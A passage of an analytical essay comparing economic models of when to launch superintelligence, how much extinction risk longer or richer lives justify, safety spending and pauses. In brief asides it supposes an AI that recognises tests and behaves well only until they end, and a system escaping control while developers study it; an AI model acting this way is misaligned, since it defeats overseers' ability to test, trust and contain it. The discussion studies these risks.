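If γ is 2, the formula becomes 7 − 1/c. A year of life is worth 6 today, 6.5 if income doubles and 6.9 if it rises tenfold. As income keeps rising, the value approaches a limit of 7, only a sixth more than today. If γ is 3, the limit is 6.5. If γ is 1, there is no limit, and every doubling of income adds the same amount.

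This limit also restricts the risks that money can compensate for. If γ is 2 and income would otherwise stay constant, nobody should accept more than a 1-in-7 chance of death for any amount of money, even though the same people would accept tiny risks for $10 million per expected death. Unlimited income would make life at most 1.17 times as good, so if Bostrom's quality multiplier is 2, most of the improvement would have to come from something else. In Bostrom's model with 10% yearly safety progress, discounting starts to favour an earlier launch at a multiplier of 1.23, which is also more than income alone could provide.

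The limit may not stay fixed, however. Tom Houlden (2024), whose summary and extension of Jones's paper is also called *The AI Dilemma*, reports an objection from the economist Philip Trammell. Unlimited wealth would buy a better life today than it would have a thousand years ago, because better medicines and other products are now available. If AI keeps inventing such products, ū could rise, and Jones's formula would understate the gain.

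### How much risk faster growth justifies

In Jones's simpler model, people choose how long to run an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. A year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption, so a 1% risk of extinction is as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and they should stop running the AI when the ratio reaches ten.

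With γ at 1, people should stop using the AI after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the risk of extinction is twice as high, at 2% a year, it costs 12% of consumption from the start, so they should never switch the AI on.

Jones's fuller model is closer to Bostrom's because the whole extinction risk comes at once, and the only choice is to launch now or never. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. A successful launch raises growth to 10%, or makes income infinite immediately, and may also halve the death rate. Later years count for 1% less per year, apart from the chance of dying. The thresholds are:

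| Curvature over income (γ) | 10% growth | Death rate halved, growth unchanged | 10% growth and death rate halved | Infinite income | Infinite income and death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 28.3% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 1.5 | 10.3% | 26.5% | 33.7% | 16.7% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 25.8% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25.4% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Jones doesn't give the row for a γ of 1.5 or the column for halving only the death rate, but both follow from his formula.

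When γ is close to 1, growth alone justifies a one-in-three risk of extinction, and infinite income justifies almost any risk. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature uses values above 1. When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite income isn't worth a 10% risk. Part of the reason is that incomes would keep growing without AI, so some of the gain from a launch would have come later anyway. With γ at 2, accounting for this growth lowers the highest risk worth accepting for infinite income from 14% to 7%.

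When money is the only benefit, the threshold therefore depends heavily on γ. harsimony (2024) puts people's measured γ at about 1.5 in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, on the blog Splitting Infinity, which would give thresholds of 10% for fast growth and 17% for infinite income. The price of life matters less. If Jones had used $56,000 for average consumption, as he did in a later study, a year of life would be worth about 4.5 times consumption. With γ at 2, the threshold for fast growth would then rise from 4.9% to 6.3%.

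### Why longer lives count for more

Halving the death rate makes the threshold much less sensitive to γ. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both change people's chances of being alive. Extra income is worth less to people who already have a high income, but in his model an extra year of life loses value only because later years are discounted.

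We can check how much of the threshold comes from mortality by leaving out income growth altogether. The discounted version of Bostrom's now-or-never formula then applies:

(m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ) = (1% − 0.5%)/(1% + 1%) = 25%.

When γ is 3, longer lives account for 25 of the 26.5 percentage points of accepted extinction risk. Faster growth adds little, even though 10% annual growth would make people more than 100 times richer within 50 years.

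The same formula explains why Jones's thresholds are so far below Bostrom's 97%. Replacing Jones's assumptions with Bostrom's one at a time gives:

| Death rate before launch | Death rate after launch | Pure time preference | Now-or-never threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 25% |
| 1% | 0.07% | 1% | 46% |
| 2.5% | 0.07% | 1% | 69% |
| 2.5% | 0.07% | 0% | 97% |

Income growth barely changes how much extinction risk is acceptable. Adding 10% growth to Bostrom's case, with γ at 2, raises the threshold only from 97.1% to 97.4%. Jones and Bostrom would largely agree if they made the same assumptions about death rates and distant years.

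Jones's 1% death rate is closer to the current rate than Bostrom's 2.5%, but holding it constant gives people an average of 100 years left instead of about 40. In a now-or-never choice, that longer remaining life exaggerates what people would lose in a catastrophe. If a launch doubled their remaining life from 40 years to 80 instead of from 100 to 200, the threshold would be 36% instead of 25%.

### Rich and poor

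Jones points out that poor people should accept more risk than rich people for the same rate of growth, because extra income does more for them. With γ at 2, an American who consumes about $17,000 a year has a threshold of 12% for growth alone, compared with 4.9% for the average American. This supports Bostrom's view that poor people have more to gain from a launch, at least when the choice is now or never.

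But the formula fails for the very poor. With γ at 2, it gives no value to a year of life for anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year, a seventh of the American average. With γ at 3, the cut-off is about $11,000. Billions of people live on less than that and don't consider themselves better off dead. Jones notes that a year of life should be worth at least a year's consumption, since people would give up that consumption to stay alive. His thresholds are therefore much more reliable for the average American than for the average person worldwide.

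### When people can wait for safer AI

Jones leaves out the option of delay, but notes that it may be best to wait until further safety work can no longer lower the risk. Adding Bostrom's version of safety progress to Jones's model makes the highest acceptable risk much lower. Suppose that γ is 2, a successful launch brings 10% growth and halves the death rate, and safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. Launching at once is then better than waiting only if the risk is below about 5%, compared with 29% when the choice is now or never. With γ at 1.01, the option to wait lowers the threshold from 57% to 9%.

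Houlden extended Jones's simpler model, in which people can run the AI for a while and then switch it off. He first allowed the economy to grow by 2% a year when the AI was off. With γ at 1.01, AI growth of 10% and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, this change cut the best running time from 37 years to 15. With γ at 2 or more, it was no longer worth running the AI at all, because ordinary growth would eventually make people rich without the risk.

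He then assumed that AI would bring 30% growth, and that a six-month pause would cut its yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In the most favourable case, the pause raised the value of the future by 3.27%. In others, it lowered that value by around 0.4% because it delayed the growth.

Houlden also looked for the best length of pause, assuming the risk kept falling throughout. He originally found that a pause was worthwhile only if safety improved quickly and people either valued extra income highly or discounted the future little. In August 2025, he reported a mistake in the code, which had settled on pause lengths that were better than similar lengths but not the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing is worthwhile in more cases, so his original table understates how useful pauses are.

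Even the corrected results don't apply directly to a presentist planner, because Houlden holds the population constant. Newborns replace everyone who dies during a pause, so those deaths don't count as a loss.

### Counting people not yet born

Jones's planner adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date, including people born after the launch. This seems to rule out using his results for living people alone, but births enter the model in only one place. If births add a share b to the population each year and deaths remove a share m, the total weight on each future year shrinks at the rate

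ρ − b + m.

Jones sets ρ − b at 1%. That could describe a planner with a 2% time preference who counts future people, in a population with a 1% birth rate, or a presentist with a 1% time preference, who ignores everyone not yet born. Both accept the same risks, so all the thresholds in Jones's main table also hold for the presentist.

Removing time preference raises the extinction risk a presentist would accept for longer lives. With γ at 2, the threshold for 10% growth and a halved death rate rises from 29% to 52%. The threshold for growth alone falls from 4.9% to 3.5%, because the planner gives more weight to distant years, when people would have been rich anyway.

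Jones also tries a value of −0.45% for ρ − b, so that births more than offset discounting. With γ at 2 and infinite income, the threshold then falls from 7% to 3% if death rates stay the same, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves them. The weight on future years falls by 0.55% a year without AI but by only 0.05% a year if AI halves death rates, because lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. This result doesn't apply to presentists, because they could reach it only by valuing later years more than earlier ones.

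It also seems to contradict Bostrom's claim in *Astronomical Waste* that a planner who counts future people should put safety far ahead of speed, but Bostrom was comparing an early launch with a late one, while Jones's planner must launch now or never get the lower death rate. If the planner could delay, people who will live in a thousand years would have little reason to want a launch this year.

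In the Splitting Infinity post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony changes the population part of the model, reasoning that an AI able to double lifespans could surely affect birth rates too. If a launch with infinite income raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the threshold is 52%, compared with about 30% in Jones's version. Fast enough population growth would justify even certain extinction, which makes no sense, so harsimony also tries giving extra people less weight as the population grows. One version gives a threshold of 36% and a more cautious one gives 8%. A presentist can ignore these differences, since they all come from how much weight additional people get.

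### Paying to make AI safer

The same price of life can show how much people should pay to reduce the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones begins by comparing AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Many experts think catastrophic risks from AI over the next decade or two are at least as large, so he suggests that similar spending might be worthwhile. The comparison shows what people were willing to give up in an emergency, but Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

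His main argument uses the $10 million value of a life, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger is up to two decades away, spending around 5% of GDP every year could be justified, depending on how much the money reduces the risk.

Jones then built a model in which people choose how much to spend on reducing a one-time risk before it arrives. He concludes that at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he put that at more than $310 billion a year for the United States. He ran 10 million simulations with different levels of risk, effectiveness and other inputs. The best spending averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP, but in about a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did too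 little to reduce it.

The figures in Jones's draft of March 2025 are hard to reconcile with his own price of life. In his central case, the risk is 1%, safety work can remove at most half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter. The recommended spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. At $85,000 of GDP per person, this costs about $134,000 per person. But at $10 million a life, the 0.33-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth only $33,000 per person.

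The draft appears to mix units of time, measuring the value of life in years of consumption but counting a decade of spending as if it cost only one year's share of income. If the full cost is counted, the first dollar spent in the central case buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. Under the draft's input ranges, some spending would then be worthwhile in roughly one simulation in six, instead of two in three. The published chapter reaches the same conclusion as the draft, and the results Jones gave in the interview match the draft's simulations.

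Spending 1% of GDP a year can be worthwhile if the risk is higher than Jones assumes or the spending reduces it more effectively. Over ten years, it would cost about $8,500 per person, so it would need to cut the risk of extinction by 0.085 percentage points to be worthwhile. With the effectiveness in Jones's central case, that requires a starting risk of at least 2.5%, ignoring discounting. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Anyone who accepts those estimates can therefore justify spending 1%, but not by relying on his simulations.

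### What governments would get for their money

Shulman and Thornley assess the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI with the cost-benefit tests that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They count any event that kills at least five billion people as a global catastrophe. They estimate that a package of precautions would cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the risk of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

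With a world population below nine billion, each American has at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in a catastrophe of that size. The package would therefore save about 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, and discount the total at 7% a year for ten years, which leaves a benefit of $646 billion. Around 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them alone is about $517 billion, more than the package costs.

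Their case is stronger on less cautious assumptions. They think the package is more likely to cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that reduction, the Department's main value of a life, and a 3% discount rate, its benefits would be over 20 times its cost.

Shulman and Thornley base the crucial figure, the 0.1 points, on judgement rather than measurement. It implies that a dollar reduces risk about 30 times as much as in Jones's central case. Most of the spending they propose would go on pandemics, and at most $10 billion on AI safety and governance. They may well be right that the cheapest precautions are very good value, since governments have hardly begun to buy them. But that doesn't show that spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI safety would be equally good value.

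### Accepting a risk while paying to reduce it

Together, these results imply a world in which governments pay a lot to avoid extinction while society goes ahead with risky technology. The two policies are consistent, though a reader of the Splitting Infinity post called this "a pretty weird world". Suppose that γ is 2 and that a successful launch would bring 10% growth and halve the death rate. Launching at a 10% risk of extinction is then better than never launching, because the risk is below the 29% threshold. Launching at a 9% risk would be better still, and people should be willing to pay for the difference.

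People should pay more to make AI safer than to avoid an equal ordinary danger. In this example, life after a successful launch is worth about 1.4 times as much as life without one, so cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth about $140,000 per person instead of $100,000. The better the future AI might bring, the more risk people should accept if they have no safer way to reach it, and the more they should pay to reduce that risk.

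When utility is sharply curved over income (high γ), people who are already rich lose little by giving up some consumption, but they would lose all their remaining years in a catastrophe. They should therefore refuse large risks for more money, accept larger ones for longer lives, and spend heavily on safety if that spending works. Spending also has an advantage over delaying AI, because some people would die before a delayed AI arrived.

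Individual companies have much weaker reasons to pay. Jones told Gilson that AI labs face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab expects the others to race no matter what it does and may also believe it is safer than they are. He suggested funding safety research with a tax on AI chips, so that every lab would contribute and none would be at a disadvantage.

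## When a short pause before deployment pays

Bostrom's basic timing model assumes that superintelligence could be launched today, although it doesn't exist yet, and that safety work cuts the risk by the same proportion every year. The later models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* separate the years before a system is ready from any deliberate pause afterwards, and let the rate of safety progress change over time. They lead to the paper's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it.

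### A burst of safety progress

Before a superintelligent system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors, so Bostrom expects moderate safety progress. Once the system is ready, they can run it in confinement, look for ways it fails and use its abilities to speed up their work. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". The easiest problems soon run out, and progress falls back to its earlier pace and then slows further.

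Bostrom quantifies this in eight scenarios. In one, early development takes five years, during which safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year. When the system is ready, the rate of reduction jumps to 70% a year for 3.6 months. It then drops to 25% a year for one year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The planner discounts later years at 3%, expects life after launch to be twice as good as life before it, and has a curvature over life-years of 0.26.

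Suppose the risk starts at 50%. Five years of early work lower it to 38.7%. The burst brings it down to 27% within 3.6 months, and another year brings it to 20.2%. The planner then launches, 1.3 years after the system became ready, because a further year would lower the risk by only about one percentage point.

The planner stops there because the launch-now threshold depends on how fast the risk is falling. If we ignore curvature, the threshold is about 3% when safety work cuts the risk by 70% a year, 12% at 25% a year, 37% at 5% and 53% at 2%. Waiting is worthwhile during the burst of safety progress, but when progress slows, a risk that was too high the day before can become acceptable.

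Bostrom's table for the eight scenarios contains 44 pauses longer than zero. Of these, 32 end exactly when a stage of progress ends, after 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. The recommended lengths therefore mostly reflect the stage lengths he chose.

### Hurrying towards the pause

In the next version, the planner can also shorten early development, even to zero. The table compares the two versions for the same scenario. The risks are calculated from Bostrom's rates, and the launch dates are measured from today.

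| Risk today | Best pause once the system is ready | Launch date and risk with five years of early development | Launch date and risk if early development can be shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 5.3 years, 2.7% | 3.6 months, 3.5% |
| 20% | 9.4 months | 5.8 years, 9.4% | 1.3 years, 10.5% |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years, 20.2% | 1.3 years, 26.1% |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 7.2 years, 30.9% | 7.2 years, 30.9% |

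At a 50% risk, the planner skips early development, pauses for 1.3 years and launches five years sooner, at a risk six percentage points higher. At 80%, the planner needs several years of ordinary 5% progress anyway, and those years can come before or after the system is ready without changing the launch date.

The case for hurrying is weaker than the case for pausing because it relies more on Bostrom's high death rate. If deaths start at their actual rate of 0.75% a year and rise as people age, the best launch date at a 50% risk is about six years away instead of 1.3. Shortening early development would then bring the launch forward by only about half a year. If early development takes its usual five years, the pause is still 1.3 years. At a 20% risk, skipping early development is still best.

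The model also assumes that rushing does no harm beyond the loss of safety progress, but developers who rush might build a more dangerous system or leave themselves less able to study it. Bostrom thinks the arrival date will be harder to influence than the pause, because the date depends on technical difficulty and on investment driven by competition. He also expects a small change in the length of the pause to matter more than an equally small change in the arrival date.

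### Tests and a rule for launching

So far the planner has known the risk exactly. In another version of the model, the risk when the system becomes ready is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Safety work lowers it on the same schedule as before. The system takes a test each time this work has removed another fifth of the risk, and its chance of failing equals its current risk.

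The planner updates their beliefs after each test result. By the first test, the average estimate of the risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers it to 24%, while a failure raises it to 64%. If the system passes and safety work then removes another fifth of the risk, a second pass lowers the estimate to about 13%. The best plan is therefore a rule for launching based on the planner's beliefs at each stage, rather than a date set in advance.

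In the scenario where the system is ready immediately and later progress falls to 5% a year, the average wait under this rule is 1.4 years if the true risk starts at 1%, and 8.9 years if it starts at 99%. A planner who knew the risk was 1% would launch at once, so not knowing the risk delays the launch by more than a year on average even when the system is fairly safe.

Tests can also be useful when they make a launch riskier on average. In that scenario, where later progress is 5% a year, tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%, which leaves the planner 3.6% better off. If later progress is 10% a year, they shorten the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, but the planner is still 3.0% better off.

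Bostrom says the gains are small partly because he assumes the tests are infrequent and insensitive. They can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. On the other hand, he assumes that dangerous systems fail them more often, which might not be true of a system that could recognise a test and behave well until it ended. The tests are also useless unless the people in charge are willing to delay after a failure.

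### If death rates change during the pause

Nearly superintelligent AI could change death rates before anyone deploys superintelligence. Bostrom thinks that if death rates changed a lot, they would more likely rise than fall. Such AI might provoke a war or help people make biological weapons or large numbers of armed drones, whereas new medicines need trials and take time to reach patients. The table shows how the best length of pause changes with the death rate in the scenario with five years of early development.

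| Death rate during the pause | 20% risk today | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles to 5% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| Stays at 2.5% | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.7 years |
| Falls to 0.07% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 7.4 years | 15.1 years |
| Falls to 0.07%, with discounting at 1.5% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 22.2 years | 31.2 years |

The word "doubles" understates the disaster in the top row, where a 5% death rate would kill about 400 million people in the first year, compared with 62 million now. The actual rate lies between the second and third rows, so realistic pauses are probably longer than Bostrom's main figures.

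When the death rate falls to 0.07%, a launch no longer extends anyone's life. It can still be worthwhile because the model assumes that launching doubles the quality of life and that people prefer to have that improvement sooner.

### Life extension without superintelligence

Expecting a medical breakthrough could justify a longer wait. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. They might then prefer to launch in 50 years, because most of them would still be alive. Over those 50 years, they would face about the same risk of death as people now face in less than ten.

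One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates the chance of a breakthrough in longevity medicine in the next 20 to 40 years. Bostrom didn't give a probability in his reply. He agreed that better longevity medicine would make the best wait longer, but said that progress had been slow and that expensive treatments might not reach enough people. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up this research, which would be another reason to pause as late as possible.

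As a rough calculation, suppose that launching superintelligence today carries a 50% risk of extinction, and that this risk falls by 1% of its current level each year. In 20 years, people will learn whether medicine can give everyone still alive another 1,400 years without superintelligence. If it can't, they will launch then, at a 41% risk; otherwise they never will. Without discounting, at Bostrom's constant death rate, waiting 20 years beats launching today only if the chance of the medical breakthrough is above about 53%. If the death rate instead starts at its actual level and rises with age, a 7% chance is enough to make waiting 20 years better than any plan that ignores the possible breakthrough.

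People who doubt that superintelligence could extend life that much should doubt that ordinary medicine could do it too. But anyone who thinks ordinary medicine has even a modest chance of doing it has a strong reason to wait when the risk is high and safety progress is slow.

### What supports the burst

Bostrom supports the burst with a plausibility argument that researchers should learn more from the real system than from its predecessors. He offers no measurements to support the rates of 70% and 25%.

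His advice depends on safety work progressing faster once the system is ready. If progress stayed at 5% a year after that point, the best pause at a 50% starting risk would be about four years, and the planner would then launch at a risk of 31%. Hurrying through early development would gain nothing, because a year of safety work would be just as useful before the system was ready as afterwards.

Access to a finished system would probably help researchers find and fix visible faults quickly. But if the fixes work only in situations like those the researchers tested, safety could appear to improve rapidly while the risk of launching the system falls much less.

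The economist Li Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers that risk. He cites Amodei's argument that safety researchers can learn much more from working with current models than they could from those of a few years earlier. This fits the idea of a burst but doesn't quantify it.

### If the danger begins before deployment

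Gan models the final stretch of AI development, from an AI that can fully automate software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He takes his main figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, this stretch lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Some of the danger comes from operating each model and some from each advance to a stronger one. Three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A month of safety research at the usual level of effort reduces all later danger by 8.3%.

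In this model, the best time for a 12-month pause is at the start. If the company moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety, the pause lowers the risk from 75% to 15%, because everything the company learns reduces the risk in the dangerous months that follow. Gan also tested Bostrom's idea that research becomes more productive as AI improves. Tripling its productivity by the end of the period doesn't change the best starting date. Starting later helps noticeably only if productivity triples and half of what researchers learn early on also stops being useful. In that case, the best pause starts after about nine months and leaves a final risk of 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

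This burst is much milder than Bostrom's, in which safety research becomes about 23 times as productive when the rate of progress jumps from 5% to 70% a year. The two models also differ on how dangerous a finished system is before deployment. Bostrom assumes it is harmless until launch, but in Gan's model an advanced system can escape control while developers are studying it, so a pause that begins in the last two months can raise the total risk if productivity hasn't increased. A late pause is therefore attractive only if developers can keep the system contained.

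Gan also asks what a regulator could guarantee without knowing how productive safety research is. His regulator wants to keep the risk below about 5% a month across three companies and to delay no advance by more than a year. No policy can guarantee both if productivity is below 57% of his central estimate. At 69%, a company can meet both limits by spending a year entirely on safety and then developing AI at the usual pace while still putting all its spare computing power into safety. The total risk falls to 8%, but customers get no service for 30 months.

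Gan doesn't count ordinary deaths during the delay. A presentist would, but at the current death rate, less than 1% of people alive today would die in the extra year. That loss is small compared with the benefit of cutting the risk of losing control from 75% to 8%, even if losing control killed only some of the people alive today.

### A pause by one company or country

A pause at one company may delay dangerous AI capabilities by much less than the length of the pause, because its rivals carry on. For example, a six-week pause in training at a leading company might delay them by only three days.

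The less a company's pause delays AI worldwide, the fewer people alive today die during the delay. About 7 million people die in six weeks, but fewer than 520,000 in three days. At a 20% risk and the actual death rate, a three-day delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.004 percentage points. Six weeks of extra safety work at a leading company could plausibly lower it that much, if rivals don't use the time to overtake the company with something more dangerous. But Bostrom expects the extra time to help least if the company pauses before its next model exists.

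He likes the idea of a leading company using up its lead on precautions, because the pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. Governments could impose a longer pause, but they would be more likely to keep it in place too long. He also suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

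*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) applies a similar model to two rival countries. The leader is six months ahead but can pause for 12 months before being overtaken, because its rival advances mostly by copying at first and slows down as there is less left to copy. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause lowers it to 29% if only the leader pauses and 27% if both do.

Longer joint pauses do better only if the first country to finish can make the world safe. On that assumption, a 24-month pause leaves a 7% risk, but the risk is 79% if the other country still has to complete its own dangerous development.

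Agreements also become harder to keep during a pause, because computing power keeps growing and a country that cheats can advance faster. After two years, the follower would need less than six months to catch up instead of 12. Under Gan's assumptions about costs and payoffs, an agreement can last about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 32 months, and requiring both countries to do the same safety research extends it to about 25. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in just over four months, and the agreement couldn't start without cheaper monitoring.

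Gan's payoffs are illustrative, so the exact dates mean little. Still, an agreement of roughly this length would be long enough for Bostrom's 1.3-year pause but much too short for his 6.3-year one.

### Could a pause last forever?

A planner who reruns Bostrom's basic model every year still eventually launches the AI, because the remaining wait shrinks as the risk falls. This is true even if the planner also counts everyone born since the last calculation.

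Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year, while the whole population's annual death rate stays at 0.75%. A planner who counts only people alive today launches after about 15 years, because their death rate rises as they age. A planner who also counts newborns as they arrive launches after 20 years, when the risk reaches 6%.

A planner who doesn't notice that safety progress has stalled can keep postponing indefinitely. Under Bostrom's basic model, someone who expects a 50% risk to fall by 10% a year will plan to wait 9.4 years. If the risk never falls, they will make the same plan every year. If they realise that research has stalled, they should launch at once under the model, since waiting no longer makes AI safer. Never launching is best only if progress stops while the risk is above 97% in the basic model, or above about 72% with a 3% discount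 rate and a life twice as good.

Bostrom gives two other reasons deployment might be postponed endlessly. Decision-makers might steeply discount the immediate future, or new ones might keep replacing them. In both cases, they fail to carry out a plan. A presentist can avoid this by committing to a rule in advance, but a government or international body that reviews the decision every year would find that harder.

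### How a pause can backfire

Even if a perfectly managed pause would help, an attempt to pause might not. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists more than a dozen ways it could go wrong. People might pause too early, decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. If nobody heeded warnings about AI and no catastrophe followed, those who gave them would lose credibility. Regulation might add paperwork without improving safety.

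Development could also move underground, to less cooperative countries or into military programmes exempt from the rules. Countries might cheat on an agreement, or go to war over accusations of cheating. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden and more dangerous leap when training resumed. Bostrom also worries about recession, political extremism and a backlash from AI companies. A pause would leave the world exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could reduce, and the powers needed to enforce it might lead to totalitarianism or a permanent ban.

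One commenter answered the list point by point, writing that a pause might have been too early in 2023 but probably wouldn't be in 2026. The commenter argued that the economy prospered before advanced AI and could do so again, and that controlling large data centres should be no harder than controlling nuclear material, which hasn't required a totalitarian world government. In the commenter's view, a successful pause would also stop work on chips and algorithms, and would end once people agreed either that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking.

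The commenter's most general reply was that many items on the list describe a failed pause and so aren't arguments against a successful one. This is a fair point about the goal, but campaigners and governments can't guarantee success, so they have to weigh how likely an attempt is to fail and how much harm a failure would do.

In Gan's two-country model, for example, if the follower is racing, a cap on monthly risk in the leading country lowers the danger from that country's own AI from 75% to 65% but raises the worldwide danger from 80% to 97%. Forcing the leader's companies to use older models for their research lowers the domestic danger to 68% and raises the worldwide danger to 87%. Both rules slow the leader most when AI is already very capable, which gives a less careful rival time to catch up.

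The worry about a sudden leap depends on when the pause happens. Gan considers a 12-month pause at one company in which safety research achieves nothing while computing power continues to grow. A pause at the start of the final 18 months still lowers the risk by about five percentage points, because the company later spends less time at the most dangerous levels. A pause after about month 13 raises it. These results assume that a given advance is no more dangerous when it happens quickly, which people who fear a sudden leap dispute.

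## Whether people alive today would accept these risks

Most people might refuse an AI launch even if it would raise everyone's life expectancy. They may want other things more than extra years, or object to someone else taking the gamble for them. Bostrom's thresholds show how risky a launch could be and still lengthen or improve lives under his assumptions, but they don't measure whether people would accept that risk.

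### What people want besides a longer life

In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that quality-adjusted life-years leave out much of what ordinary people care about. People want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. In the surgery comparison, Kulveit wrote, a utilitarian planner decides whether and when to operate without considering the patient's own preferences.

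Bostrom agreed that people care about their living relatives, which he had already discussed, and that they want the world not to end, which he thought belonged in a different analysis. But people alive today have that second preference too. A woman of 40 who hopes humanity will outlast her would lose more in a catastrophe than her remaining years, even if the analysis gives no weight to future people themselves.

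Jones's model, like Bostrom's, treats a 10% chance of human extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people feel extinction is worse, and that taking this into account could lower the accepted risk.

We can estimate by how much. Suppose that living people consider extinction k times as bad as losing the same years of life in separate deaths that leave humanity to carry on. If they have 40 years left without a launch and L years after a successful one, the now-or-never threshold is

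(L − 40)/(L + 40(k − 1)).

The last column of the table shows Jones's model after the same adjustment, with 10% growth, a halved death rate and a curvature of 2 over income.

| How bad extinction is, compared with separate deaths | 60 years left after launch | 1,400 years left | Jones's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 33% | 97% | 29% |
| Twice as bad | 20% | 94% | 17% |
| 10 times as bad | 4.8% | 77% | 3.9% |
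| 100 times as bad | 0.5% | 25% | 0.4% |

Kulveit's objection therefore matters most when the expected gain is modest. Someone who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as separate deaths should accept less than a 5% risk for 20 extra years, but would accept a 77% risk for 1,360 extra years. People would refuse a 1% risk in Bostrom's main case only if they considered extinction more than 3,000 times as bad as separate deaths, or if they refused to trade humanity's survival for any gain in lifespan.

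The option to wait lowers these figures a lot. With the actual death rate and 10% yearly safety progress, the launch-now threshold is 6% if extinction is no worse than separate deaths. It falls to 4.9% if extinction is ten times as bad and to 1.7% if it is a hundred times as bad, provided the planner still respects the wishes of people who die during the wait.

Some people may not want the gain. One commenter pointed out that many people, religious or not, distrust attempts to escape death and would find a world of superintelligence and biological immortality repellent. If half the population saw no value in living longer than people do now, the average gain would still be large enough for a threshold of 94%, but that half would be risking their lives for something they didn't want.

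### Whether public decisions can ignore future people

Another commenter objected more harshly, comparing the person-affecting stance to advice for someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't mind killing other people to avoid it. The commenter called this goal "deeply sociopathic" and wrote that society shouldn't, and luckily doesn't, base its decisions on such a stance.

The comparison with a selfish killer is unfair, since a presentist planner gives every living stranger full weight. Another reader replied that many people who devote much of their lives to helping others sincerely hold person-affecting views, and that it isn't obvious that altruism requires creating new happy people while existing ones suffer. The critic argued more convincingly that Bostrom describes his considerations in the subtitle as "for existing people", and existing people care about the future of humanity. A model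 that is indifferent to extinction, apart from the deaths it involves, doesn't fully represent them.

Bostrom answered that real political decisions usually have an even narrower basis than his. He said that voters and governments give little weight to people who might exist thousands of years from now, and relatively little to living people in other countries. The critic cited climate policy, which governments plan decades ahead, and nuclear waste, which they plan to contain for hundreds of years. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on those problems than on amenities for the current population. He suspected that their net spending on future generations might even be negative, because they borrow so much to pay for present consumption.

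A supporter of the paper similarly argued that counting only living people's welfare captures most of what individuals want, because people mostly care about themselves, their families and their friends. The supporter cited falling birth rates across the world, political debate that is mostly about the living, and people's continued choice of cheap fossil fuels despite concern for the climate.

This is good evidence that people value future generations less than themselves, but much weaker evidence that they would accept having no future generations. A couple who decide against children because they can't afford a bigger flat may still be horrified at the idea of nobody having any. The critic drew the same distinction between caring less about future people and being indifferent to extinction. A value of k between 10 and 100 would fit both the behaviour and the horror, although no one in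 the exchange offered a way to measure k.

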